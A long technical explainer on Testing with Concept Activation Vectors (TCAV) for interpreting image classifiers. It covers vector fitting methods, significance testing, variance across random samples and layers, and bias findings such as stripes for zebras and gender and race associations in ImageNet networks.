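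Differences in scale between activations cause a similar problem. Multiplying one activation's values by a thousand also multiplies the concept's effect on that activation by a thousand, but logistic regression without a penalty on its weights then gives the activation a thousandth of its previous weight. Rescaling the activations before fitting helps, though Pahde and colleagues say analysts commonly skip this step.

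To test the argument on trained networks, they needed to know a concept's true direction, so they added timestamps to skin-lesion photographs, brightened hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. Comparing a network's activations for the same picture with and without the change gives the true direction for that picture. In VGG16, an older network, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the support vector machine's vector was at all 13 convolutional layers, for all three datasets. The support vector machine separated the pictures better, as expected.

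Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to test the TCAV score itself. Exactly one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each of ten classes, and the other parts varied at random, so a network could only classify the birds correctly by using the defining part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the other methods gave scores closer to 0.5. In a ResNet-18, all the methods reached the maximum distance. Pahde and colleagues measured only the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 would also have counted as a success. However, their maps of individual images show mostly positive sensitivity on the defining part for the difference of means.

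The difference of means is therefore the better default for TCAV. Pahde and colleagues still recommend a classifier for deciding whether a concept is present in a picture, since that task requires separating pictures with the concept from those without it. The argument for the means also assumes that the distracting signal is independent of the concept, which is often untrue in real photographs. *ConceptBasis* (2026) gives the example of a direction for "airplane" that also captures sky. Averaging can't cancel the sky if it appears mostly in the airplane pictures. *ConceptBasis* instead fits the directions of many labelled concepts jointly, so that the sky label can account for the sky, but this requires labels for every concept that might interfere.

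### Concepts that don't lie along a line

All these methods assume that a single flat boundary can separate the positives from the negatives. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail even in a network that separates its classes perfectly. For example, the activations for tigers, lions, zebras and cows could form four clusters at the corners of a square, with the two striped animals at opposite corners. A straight line could then separate any one animal from the rest, but not tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

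Crabbé and van der Schaar's alternative uses a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which can enclose several separate clusters. The score is the fraction of a class's examples whose activations fall inside the concept's region. For handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, this score had correlations of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 with the share of each class that shows the concept, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They take this as a sign of better explanations, but their score doesn't use the gradient of the class logit, so it measures whether the network encodes the concept, not whether the prediction depends on it.

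Bai and colleagues keep the gradient. They train a second network, usually a copy of the first, to predict the concept, and write c(a) for its output. Their sensitivity for a single concept is

(∇c · ∇h) / ‖∇c‖²,

where ∇c and ∇h are the gradients of the concept and the class logit, and ‖∇c‖ is the length of the first. The concept's direction can now differ from image to image. If c is a plain weighted sum, the result always has the same sign as ordinary TCAV sensitivity. On data with human-labelled concepts, the method's top 30 concepts recovered 6% more of the relevant ones than those of ordinary concept vectors when each method used its best layer, and 30% more on average over layers. The price is a concept network to train, which takes away some of the convenience of testing any idea with a few dozen pictures. Bai and colleagues also warn that if a layer holds redundant information, the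 concept network may rely on different parts of it than the classifier does.

### Checking a fitted vector

One obvious check on the readout is its accuracy on images not used to fit it. Accuracy on the fitting images is nearly worthless, because with 100,352 activations and 120 pictures, some flat boundary will separate almost any two groups, even random ones. Kim and colleagues set aside a test set a third the size of the fitting set. With 30 positives and 30 negatives for fitting, the test set has 20 images, so each mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept, because accuracy stayed high with more images than that in the three networks they checked.

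Low readout accuracy may mean only that the analyst chose the wrong layer. Kim and colleagues found that readouts for colours did well throughout the network, while those for objects and people improved in the later layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and ranked textures by how early and how well readouts could detect them. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last. Accuracy also depends on the negative examples. On chest X-rays, it was lower when these were images labelled as lacking the concept than when they were random images. Nicolson and colleagues found the reverse for melanoma.

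Accuracy is more useful for rejecting concept vectors than for ranking them, because the vector that separates the pictures best may point further from the concept's direction than a less accurate one.

Sorting images shows more directly what a vector responds to. The analyst takes pictures that were not used in the fitting, computes the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and v, and looks at the pictures with the highest and lowest similarity. Kim and colleagues sorted striped images by their "CEO" vector and found that pinstripes ranked first, an association that accuracy alone would not have shown. They also sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" vector, and the top three all showed women wearing neckties, so that vector seems to have captured the intended concept.

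A concept vector's largest weights also help show what it represents. For vectors fitted to timestamps in skin-lesion photographs, Pahde and colleagues checked which image regions mattered most to the units with the largest weights. The difference of means gave large weights to units that respond to the timestamp, while the support vector machine also gave large weights to units that respond to other things.

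Finally, one can synthesize an image that matches the vector as strongly as possible. Starting from random pixels, a program computes how changing each pixel would move the activations along v, adjusts all the pixels slightly to move them further, and repeats. Kim and colleagues did this for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and judged that the resulting patterns reflected the concepts. But a viewer who knows that a pattern is supposed to show a corgi will more easily see one. It would be more convincing if people could name the concept without having seen the label.

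## Repeating the test across random samples and layers

Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a concept vector with a TCAV score, so the score alone doesn't show whether the vector means anything. If "striped" scores 0.8 for zebras, an analyst has to check how often a meaningless vector would score that high. The score might also change with a new draw of random images or at another layer.

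### Testing against 0.5

Kim and colleagues fit the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random negatives each time, and compute a score from each fit. A meaningless vector should raise the class logit about as often as it lowers it, so they check whether the average score differs from 0.5. For n fits whose scores have mean m and standard deviation s, their t-test computes

t = (m − 0.5) / (s / √n).

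The denominator is the standard error, an estimate of how far the average of n scores differs from its long-run value by chance. Together, t and n determine the p-value, the probability of an average at least this far from 0.5 if the long-run average were exactly 0.5. The test is two-sided, so a concept that consistently lowers the logit, with scores near 0.1, passes as easily as one with scores near 0.9.

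Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of hypotheses. They correct for two hypotheses, so a threshold of 5% becomes 2.5%. This keeps the chance of any false positive across the two tests at or below 5%.

In GoogLeNet, the test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in zebras at a middle layer called mixed4a. The vectors at that layer failed the test, and wherever vectors passed, "striped" was the most important pattern. This is encouraging, but zebras are an easy case because everyone knows they have stripes, not dots. With a less familiar class, nobody could tell whether the test had removed the right vectors.

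### Random concepts as a comparison

A score can be statistically significant even when it is close to 0.5, and almost any concept will become significant if the analyst refits it often enough. Suppose the scores for a concept average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 30 fits, t is 1.1 and the p-value is about 0.28. With 500 fits, t is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001, although the concept still raises the logit for only 52% of the photographs.

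The t-test also assumes that the scores are independent. Drawing 500 batches of 50 random images without overlap requires 25,000 images. Batches from a smaller pool share images, which makes the scores more alike than independent scores would be and the p-value too small.

A worse problem is that only the negatives change between fits. If a "concept" had 50 random photographs as its positive examples, they might by luck include more outdoor scenes than usual. Since every fit uses the same 50, every vector would point partly towards outdoor scenes, and the scores might settle around 0.6. The concept would then pass the t-test despite being meaningless.

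Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept with random vectors instead. They fit each random vector to a pair of random image sets, one serving as positives and the other as negatives. Then they apply Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups have the same spread:

t = (m_c − m_r) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_r²/n_r),

where c stands for the concept and r for the random vectors. They use 30 fits per concept and require a p-value below 0.01.

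They call the average score of the random vectors the null, and find that it is often very close to 0.5. This is expected because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. The spread of the random scores is more informative, since a single random vector can score far from 0.5. If photographs of a class have similar gradients, the vector may well raise the logit for most of them or lower it for most of them.

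For example, suppose the concept's scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the random scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 30 fits of each, the original test gives t = 11, far above the 1% threshold, while Welch's test gives t = 2.1, which is below it. With 500 fits of each, Welch's t rises to 8.8, even though roughly two thirds of the random vectors score further from 0.5 than the concept's average. Welch's test is better than a comparison with 0.5, but it also compares averages, so a small difference becomes significant with enough fits.

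A stricter method would treat each random concept like the real one, giving it a fixed positive set of the same size, refitting it equally often, and recording its average score. If 3 of 200 random concepts average at least as far from 0.5 as "striped" does, the p-value is (3 + 1) / (200 + 1), or about 0.02. Extra fits can't push the p-value towards zero, because the random concepts are refit just as often. The extra computation is manageable because the analyst can reuse the gradients of the zebra photographs for every random concept.

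### A thousand tests

An analyst who tries 20 concepts on 10 classes at 5 layers runs 1,000 tests. If none of the concepts mattered, about 50 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. Correcting for two hypotheses would leave about 25 false positives, and using a 1% threshold would leave about 10.

In practice some of the effects will be real. If 100 of the 1,000 are, and the tests detect all of them, the other 900 tests will add about 45 false positives. Nearly a third of the 145 significant results would then be wrong. The surprising results, which people most want to write about, are probably wrong more often than that.

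A Bonferroni correction for all 1,000 tests requires a p-value of at most 0.00005. With the ranking method, that takes at least 19,999 random concepts, because K random concepts can't give a p-value below 1/(K + 1). The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it is meant to keep the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results below 5%, not to avoid every false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/1,000, and accepts all results up to that position.

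Results from different layers are also not independent, because the vectors at all five layers come from the same example images. A quirk in those images can affect all five results, so five significant layers are weaker evidence than five separate experiments. It is usually better to choose one hypothesis and one layer in advance, test that combination at the 5% level, and treat the other 999 combinations as a search for ideas to test on new images.

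### When more random images stop helping

Wenkmann and Garreau study how much a result depends on the number of random images, N, in each fit. They keep the positive examples fixed and measure a vector's variance across fits by summing the variances of its entries. They prove that under mild conditions this variance falls as 1/N when N is large, so using ten times as many random images cuts it to a tenth. An image's sensitivity is the dot product of its gradient with the vector, so the sensitivity's variance falls at the same rate.

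They checked this in a ResNet-50 with the patterns striped, dotted and zigzagged. For values of N from 10 to 300, they fitted 50 vectors per pattern with random images from a pool of 1,000, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They then described the results with curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the part that more random images don't remove. At one of the two layers they report, the curves were:

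| Fitting method | Variance of the vector | Variance of the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 0.0396/N + 0.00134 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.0168/N + 0.00307 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 0.0429/N + 0.00033 |

The difference of means follows the 1/N law well. Going from 10 to 300 random images cuts its variance from 0.73 to 0.03. The same increase cuts the support vector machine's variance only from 0.79 to 0.50, much less than the law predicts. This may be because its training procedure is partly random, and extra images don't remove that randomness.

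In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of the score falls at first and then levels off, even while the vector keeps getting more stable. They attribute this to class images whose sensitivity is close to zero. If an image's true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is positive in half the fits and negative in the rest, however small the noise becomes. The score depends only on the signs of the estimates, so the image keeps switching between counting fully towards the score and not counting at all.

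If an image's true sensitivity is close to zero but not exactly zero, the sign of its estimate eventually stops flipping, but this can take a very large number of random images. Suppose the true sensitivity is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√N, where N is the number of random images. With 100 random images, the estimate has the right sign 54% of the time, and with 10,000 it still has the right sign only 84% of the time.

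The flips don't cancel out over hundreds of zebra photographs, because the test uses the same vector for every photograph, and a slight turn of that vector can flip many of them in the same direction.

The leftover variance matters much more in some cases than in others. For the three patterns, it is 0.00134 with logistic regression, a standard deviation of about 0.04. A score of 0.8 would typically move to 0.76 or 0.84, which wouldn't change the conclusion. But in a small network that predicts income from census data, the leftover variance for the concept "male" reached 0.098 with a support vector machine. That is a standard deviation of 0.31, enough to turn a score of 0.7 into 0.4.

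For a stable vector, for example to edit a network's activations, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible. For a stable score, they recommend dividing the random images into many batches of modest size, fitting one vector per batch, and averaging the scores. Averaging s independent scores divides the variance by s. They divided 2,000 random images into different numbers of batches and confirmed that the variance fell as the number of batches grew. Doubling the number of batches made the computation take about 1.5 times as long.

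### One vector and a smoother vote

Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches make each vector noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the images to fit a single vector and replaces each photograph's yes-or-no vote by a number between 0 and 1:

vote = Φ(κS/τ).

Here S is the photograph's sensitivity, τ is the standard deviation of S due to the random choice of example images, and κ sets how sharply the vote rises with S. Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.98. A sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote, and a sensitivity far above τ counts as nearly a full one. The class score is the average vote.

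For the difference of means, τ follows from the variance of g · a, the photograph's gradient g times an example image's activations a:

τ² = (variance of g · a among positives) / n⁺ + (variance of g · a among negatives) / n⁻,

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Unlike 500 refits with the same positives, this formula takes into account that another set of striped pictures would have given another vector.

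Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, the vote is calibrated: it equals the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and assuming all values of the sensitivity were equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the vote has the same long-run mean as an average over s batches.

Their formulas show how the methods differ for a single photograph. Suppose the true sensitivity is positive but only 0.4 times the noise that remains when all the example images are used to compute one vector. That vector gives a positive vote with probability Φ(0.4) = 0.655. A yes-or-no vote that is positive with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.226 here.

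With five batches, each vector uses a fifth of the images, so its noise is √5 times larger and the ratio drops to 0.4/√5 = 0.18. Each batch's vote is yes with probability Φ(0.18) = 0.571. The average of the five votes also has mean 0.571, and its variance is 0.571 × 0.429 / 5 = 0.049.

The calibrated vote has a mean of Φ(0.4/√2) = 0.611, between the other two. The table's last column gives the average squared distance from 1, the vote from a vector without noise.

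| Method | Mean | Variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, yes-or-no vote | 0.655 | 0.226 | 0.345 |
| Five batches, averaged votes | 0.571 | 0.049 | 0.233 |
| One vector, calibrated vote (κ = 1) | 0.611 | 0.078 | 0.229 |
| One vector, vote matched to five batches (κ = 1/2) | 0.571 | 0.031 | 0.215 |

The matched vote has the same mean as the batch average and about a third less variance. Schnoor and colleagues prove that the vote's variance is never larger than the batch average's under their model, in which the noise follows a bell curve of known width.

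Batches do worse than a single vector when the effect is stronger. If the true sensitivity is twice the noise, a single vector gives the correct sign 98% of the time, with a squared error of 0.023. The average score across five batches is only 0.81, with a squared error of 0.065.

For a neutral photograph, whose true sensitivity is zero, the calibrated vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is therefore 1/12, a third of the variance of a yes-or-no vote, no matter how many example images go into it. An analyst with plenty of images can instead add batches and bring the variance of the average vote as close to zero as desired.

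The two groups disagree mainly because they want different things from the score. Wenkmann and Garreau want it to stay nearly the same when somebody repeats the analysis. Schnoor and colleagues also want it to be close to the score a noise-free vector would give. Low variance alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance.

Schnoor and colleagues compared the methods on bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten species. They drew sets of 40, 160 or 400 example images, 250 times each. Results varied most with the single vector and yes-or-no votes, and least with the matched vote. For every method, the variance of the class score fell as the number of images grew. It fell more slowly than 1/N, but did not level off as sharply as the theory allows. Using smooth votes barely changed which attributes ranked highest.

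The experiment also showed that all of this helps little if the direction itself is wrong. Schnoor and colleagues built two reference vectors from a separate, larger set of images. One compared all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it. The other made the comparison within each species and then averaged the results, so that differences between species mostly cancelled out. The two references could give quite different scores. The calibrated vote agreed best with the first reference, while the matched vote was generally more robust when judged by the second. For some of the smooth votes, the error against the second reference even rose slightly as the number of images increased, because the reduced noise made the difference between the two directions more visible.

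Many modest batches are probably good enough for ranking concepts, and the code for them already exists. The matched vote is preferable if example images are scarce, provided the estimate of τ is reliable.

### Why layers disagree

Repeating the test with new random images doesn't show which layer to use. One reason to choose a layer is that the readout works well there, and for objects and people that is usually a late layer. Kim and colleagues treat the readout's accuracy as a lower bound on how well each layer has learned a concept. Nicolson and colleagues mostly test late layers because, they argue, early activations contain more information that the prediction doesn't need. They also require the readout to be at least 90% accurate, but two layers can both meet that requirement and still give different scores.

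Nicolson and colleagues argue that vectors in different layers can't in general be equivalent. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. A vector u in the first layer matches a vector v in the second if adding either has the same effect on every image:

f(a + u) = f(a) + v for all a.

Differentiating both sides with respect to a removes the constant v and leaves f′(a + u) = f′(a), so the slope of f must repeat after every step u. This is only possible if f is a linear function plus a periodic one with period u. A network could in principle compute such a function, but it would be a strange coincidence if the period matched the vector for stripes.

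Even the simple rule that replaces negative numbers with zero breaks the condition. If a layer has one activation and u is 1, adding u raises the output by 1 when the activation is 2, by 0.5 when it is −0.5, and not at all when it is −3, so no single v can match all three changes.

This definition is demanding, since TCAV scores depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. By the chain rule, the sensitivity along u in the early layer for one image equals the sensitivity along Ju in the later layer, where J is the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. J varies between images, but the later layer has one concept vector for all of them. The scores can still agree if that vector is close enough to Ju for most images.

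In a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues searched for the vector in a later layer that best matched a given "striped" vector from an earlier layer. Even the best vector did not match perfectly. The later layer's ordinary "striped" vector matched less well than the best one, but better than vectors fitted to random images.

A consistency score measures how often a concept's scores conflict between layers. It is |2p − 1|, where p is the fraction of layers with a significant score in which that score lies above the null. It equals 1 if all the layers fall on the same side, 0.5 if three of four do, and 0 if they split evenly. Across 16 concepts and 6 ImageNet classes, the average was 0.868. With four layers and random signs it would be 0.375, so the layers agree far more than chance would predict. However, 14% of the cases scored 0.5 or lower, and 2.1% scored 0. On the artificial Elements images,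 the average was 0.841, with 23% at or below 0.5. These figures may slightly overstate the agreement, because they leave out layers without a significant score, and a case with only one significant layer always scores 1.

The choice of layer can change whether stripes appear to matter for a class. At layer4.1, close to the output of the ResNet-50, "striped" had a positive influence on the classes tiger and leopard. At the earlier layers tested, neither class seemed sensitive to stripes. The readouts were more than 96% accurate at every layer, so poor readouts can't explain the difference. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that vectors at different depths capture different components of a concept. For instance, an early "striped" vector might respond to parallel lines of any kind, and a later one to something more like a patterned coat. That would also explain the influence on leopard, since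 leopards have spots.

### Using the last layer as a shortcut

Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, propose to avoid testing many layers by using the penultimate one, from which the network computes its logits in a single linear step. If a is the list of activations there, the zebra logit is

h(a) = w · a + b,

where w and b are fixed numbers from training. The gradient of h is w for every image, so the sensitivity along a concept vector v is always w · v. Either all zebra photographs have positive sensitivity or none do, which is why a single vector can score only 0 or 1 there. One dot product gives the answer without any zebra photographs.

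Nicolson and colleagues had noticed the same thing but drew the opposite conclusion. They leave such layers out because the score is supposed to summarize how sensitivity varies over a class, and here it doesn't vary. Averaging over refits gives values between 0 and 1 again, but with a different meaning. An average of 0.9 over 30 fits means that the sensitivity was positive for 27 of the vectors, not for 90% of the zebras.

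The shortcut is useful only if the penultimate layer gives TCAV scores similar to those of the layers before it. Aslam and colleagues define the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. They report that, for 28 concepts in several networks, agreement was mostly above 0.75 for up to four layers before the penultimate one. In Inception V3, with vectors fitted by difference of means, agreement over the last five layers ranged from 0.72 to 1.00 on skin lesions and was 1.00 throughout on photographs of faces.

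The pattern does not hold on ImageNet, where Aslam and colleagues tested stripes on animal classes including zebra, tiger and leopard. The table lists layers of a ResNet-50, starting with the one nearest the output, and shows how well each agrees with the penultimate layer.

| Layer | Difference of means | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| layer4.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| layer4.1 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
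| layer4.0 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| layer3.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| layer3.4 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

An agreement of 0.24 means that the two layers' scores differ by 0.76 on average, so the layers give nearly opposite results. Nicolson and colleagues found the jump for tigers and leopards in the same part of this kind of network.

Even the 1.00 at layer4.2 is weak evidence. Between that layer and the penultimate one, a ResNet-50 only averages each measurement over all positions, which is another linear step. Averaging a difference of means gives the same result as subtracting the averaged means, so the two layers must give identical scores when the example images are the same. Only the results at earlier layers test the shortcut. The shortcut can also fail close to the output. In DenseNet-121, another standard network, the agreement on faces was only 0.20 at the last layer before the penultimate one.

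Aslam and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may give worse vectors on a dataset as complex as ImageNet, and recommend using the support vector machine instead. But agreement between layers doesn't show that a vector points in the right direction, since two layers can be wrong in the same way. The support vector machine's agreement also falls below 0.55 by layer3.5.

The case for the difference of means is stronger on repeatability. Over 30 fits, the standard deviation of its scores for the ResNet-50 averaged 0.05 on ImageNet and 0.11 on skin lesions, compared with 0.13 and 0.27 for the support vector machine. The two methods were about equally repeatable on a dataset of artificial shapes.

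In a comparison of three networks, the shortcut saved between 12% and 32% of the computing time. That may be worthwhile for someone who computes scores thousands of times during training, but for a single audit the saving is small compared with the risk of missing a disagreement such as the one over tigers.

### What to report

Analysts should report a TCAV score with the name of its layer and the scores from every other layer tested, including those that weren't significant. If the layers disagree, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement and mix tests of different directions. Analysts who rely on one layer should say why, and whether they chose it before or after seeing the scores.

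The report should also state how many fits were run, how many random images each used, and whether the batches overlapped. The standard deviation across fits is more informative than the standard error, because with 500 fits the standard error can be tiny even when individual scores vary widely. Readers need the average and spread of the random concepts' scores for comparison, and the total number of tests to judge how many significant results to expect by chance. At least one repetition should also use different striped pictures.

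## What the tests found in networks trained on ImageNet

Kim and colleagues tried their method on every layer of GoogLeNet and on the last three layers of Inception V3. Some of their questions had obvious answers, such as whether red matters when the networks predict "fire engine", and served as a check on the method. Others concerned gender and race, which were not among the classes the networks had learned. Most of the tests ranked a few related concepts, so the results depend partly on which concepts the researchers chose.

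In the first version of the paper, Kim and colleagues computed a cruder score by adding the whole concept vector to a photograph's activations and counting how often the probability of the class went up. They called this "a bit ad-hoc", since the size of the step depends on the vector's length. But red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and arms for dumbbells already scored higher than the concepts they were compared with, so those results don't depend on measuring only a tiny step. A bad concept vector would still make either score misleading.

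### Fire engines, zebras and dogsleds

In Kim and colleagues' test of fire engines, red scored higher than yellow, green and blue. They generated 500 pictures to define the colours, filling a colour channel with random values and leaving the others empty. The pictures contain no vehicles or streets, so the vector for red can't also represent ladders or roads, as it might have if it had come from photographs of red objects.

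This result ranks red above three other colours but doesn't compare it with ladders, wheels or flashing lights. It also doesn't show that the network misses fire engines of another colour. Kim's slides include the question "Geographical bias?" next to the ImageNet results, with a picture credited to the Australian broadcaster ABC. Some fire services paint their engines yellow or white. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) cites two studies which found that most ImageNet photographs come from Europe and the United States, and that networks trained on them do worse on pictures from elsewhere. GoogLeNet might therefore miss a larger share of yellow fire engines than red ones. Sorting photographs of fire engines by colour and counting the errors would test this, but Kim and colleagues report no such count.

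The zebra test compared stripes with dots and zigzags. Stripes scored highest, at 0.9 in the example on Kim's slides. Dots also scored high at the layer mixed4a, but the significance test removed the dot vectors there because they gave no consistent score. This is not evidence that dots have no effect.

Lace shows better than dots why the test is needed. In the first version of the paper, lace-like textures scored high for zebras, but vectors fitted to two random sets of photographs often scored fairly high as well. When Kim and colleagues compared each concept's average score with that of such random vectors, stripes passed and lace didn't. Without the random vectors, an analyst might well have published the lace result, because it would have been easy to explain by saying that lace looks a bit like stripes. Anyone would have suspected a mistake with dots.

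The test that ranked stripes above dots also left out everything in a zebra photograph that isn't a pattern. Kim and colleagues synthesized pictures to match a vector for "zebra", as opposed to "striped", and saw textures that suggested water, trees and grass. They attributed these textures to the backgrounds of the training photographs. If they are right, the network might do worse on a zebra in a stable than on one in a field, and none of the texture tests could detect that.

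The Siberian husky concept stood out for dogsleds. Kim and colleagues list this among the results that match common sense, but it differs from the other two. Red is a property of the fire engine, while the husky is a separate object in front of the sled. It is also an ImageNet class, so the network had already been trained to detect huskies. The result supports the claim that features of huskies raise the dogsled logit. To show that the breed matters, and not just the presence of dogs, the comparison concepts would have to include other dogs. Two obvious errors to look for are failing to recognize empty sleds and labeling huskies standing in snow as dogsleds.

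### A dumbbell with an arm attached

The idea of testing arms came from an image in *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesized images from random noise, as Kim and colleagues later did for concept vectors, but adjusted the pixels to raise the score of a class. They also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in real photographs, because the method doesn't work well otherwise. For one of Google's networks, the dumbbell images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues guessed that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

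A picture like this suggests that arms matter, but it doesn't measure how much. Kim and colleagues tested the hypothesis that arms raise the dumbbell logit more than other concepts do, and the results supported it. ImageNet has no label for arms, so they collected the example images by hand, 30 for each concept.

The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, although they aren't fully independent, because both follow the gradient of the dumbbell score. But they fail in different ways. A viewer can read too much into a blurry synthesized image, and a set of 30 photographs can share an accidental feature, such as bare skin or a gym in the background. It would be quite a coincidence if both problems had led to arms. The gym is harder to rule out than the skin, because "arm" is still a fair label for a picture of a bare arm.

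If the network relies on arms, it should miss dumbbells on a rack more often than dumbbells in someone's hand. It might also label a bent arm holding a bottle as a dumbbell. These are separate hypotheses, since a network could need the arm to recognize a dumbbell without mislabeling an arm that isn't holding one. Kim and colleagues report no error rates for either kind of photograph.

### Women and aprons

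Kim and colleagues also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", though they had no synthesized image or earlier study to compare this result with. The result confirmed a general suspicion that the networks were sensitive to gender. The networks may recognize an apron more easily when a woman is wearing it.

A high TCAV score doesn't show that a concept often changes the predicted label. Suppose that moving from a typical man to a typical woman raised the apron logit by 0.2 in every photograph. The TCAV score would be 1.0, but if the apron logit usually exceeded the next-highest logit by 3, the label would change in almost no photographs. If many photographs were close calls, the same increase of 0.2 could produce a noticeable difference in errors, and the score would still be 1.0.

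A natural follow-up would compare how often the network misses aprons on men and on women. The photographs would need to be matched by type of apron, because men in ImageNet may more often wear leather workshop aprons and women kitchen aprons, and the differences in colour and shape could explain a gap in errors. The original paper doesn't include this comparison, so the apron result measures the network's sensitivity but leaves open whether it makes more errors for one gender.

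### Ping-pong balls and basketballs

Kim and colleagues reported that a racial group was important to the class "ping-pong ball", and presented this as quantitative confirmation of Stock and Cisse's *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017). Stock and Cisse mention ping-pong balls in only one sentence, where they report that pictures of Asian people dressed in red are "very often" classified as ping-pong balls, but give no figures. Most of their evidence on race concerns basketball.

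Stock and Cisse studied ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. To find which photographs of basketball the network classified most robustly, they made tiny changes to each picture, designed to cause a wrong answer. The network still classified some photographs correctly after ten such steps but misclassified others after one. Stock and Cisse inspected a selection from each group and counted how many pictures showed at least one Black person and how many showed at least one white person. A picture could count towards both.

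| Basketball photographs | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Still correct after ten steps | 78% | 44% |
| Wrong after one step | about 20% | 90% |

The training images were about evenly balanced, but the photographs that the network classified most robustly were not. Stock and Cisse then searched the internet for pairs of similar pictures whose main visible difference was the skin colour of the people. In each pair they showed, the network labelled the picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the other picture a different label. This is close to an intervention, and much stronger evidence than a concept score, because the label changed on real photographs. It isn't a clean experiment, though, because two photographs found online always differ in more than one respect, and Stock and Cisse showed only selected pairs.

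No such pairs support the claim about ping-pong balls, but the TCAV result adds some evidence for it. Stock and Cisse's remark combines race with red clothing, and either could explain the association. Kim and colleagues tested a racial group without specifying clothes, so clothing alone is unlikely to explain the score unless their example photographs also happened to show a lot of red. They also used different networks from Stock and Cisse. All three networks had learned from the ImageNet photographs, so the photographs are a likelier source of the association than any one network design.

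To find out which cue the network uses, one could show it photographs of Asian and non-Asian people, with some of each group in red and some in other colours, and no ping-pong balls. If it labelled mostly the Asian people in red as ping-pong balls, it would be responding to the combination. If it labelled mostly Asian people that way whatever colour they wore, the cue would be race or something closely tied to it.

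### How photographs carry these associations

ImageNet's creators entered each class name into image search engines and paid online workers to check that the pictures contained the object, but nobody checked what else was in them. Stock and Cisse point out that this ignores that most photographs show several things, so an image with an airliner also shows a wing. Training rewards the network for using any feature that helps it choose the right label, whether the feature is part of the object or just tends to be nearby.

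In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues describe several odd scores that led them to look at the photographs again. "Baby" was important to the class "school bus", and they found that some of the pictures show young children riding in the bus or standing in front of it. "Red" was important to "cucumber", probably because cucumbers share many pictures with tomatoes and other vegetables. "Women" was important to "bikini", as expected, but so was "model women". They then noticed that most of the bikini pictures feature professional models, usually very slim, and doubted that these pictures represent bikinis in the real world.

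These results are useful leads, but the explanations came after the scores, and someone looking through a thousand photographs can find an explanation for almost any score. The lace result would have been just as easy to explain. The only significance test described in detail in that version concerns zebras, so the results for "baby" and "red" are only suggestive. For cucumbers, the next hypothesis to test would be that the network recognizes a cucumber less reliably when it is by itself than when it is in a salad.

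Stock and Cisse's figures raise a puzzle about the data. If basketball photographs show Black and white people equally often, how could the network learn to associate basketball with Black people? They suggest that Black people may be rarer in the other classes, and leave the question open. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that 2% of the pictures in each of the other 999 classes show a Black person and 20% show a white person. With classes of equal size, the share of basketball pictures among all pictures with a Black person would be

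0.53 / (0.53 + 999 × 0.02) = 2.6%.

For pictures with a white person it would be

0.55 / (0.55 + 999 × 0.20) = 0.27%.

A randomly chosen picture has a 0.1% chance of showing basketball. That chance would be 26 times as high if the picture showed a Black person, and less than three times as high if it showed a white person. Balancing the basketball photographs would therefore not remove the association between Black people and basketball. That would require checking who appears in the other classes, which is much more work. Likewise, the share of women in the apron photographs matters less than how it compares with the share in other classes.

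Stock and Cisse also found that the network often gave the label "traffic light" to a blue sky with street lamps. They focused on race because people can easily spot it, and suspect that the network has many other biases.

### Texture early, race late

In GoogLeNet, stripes affected the zebra score in earlier layers, while the racial concept tested for ping-pong balls showed a stronger signal closer to the output. Other findings about these networks fit this pattern. Synthesized pictures of texture vectors were clearest around the middle layer mixed4d and harder to recognize after it. In a ResNet-50 that Schmalwasser and colleagues trained from scratch, readouts detected textures better in the early and middle layers than in later ones. Readouts for people, however, improve towards the output.

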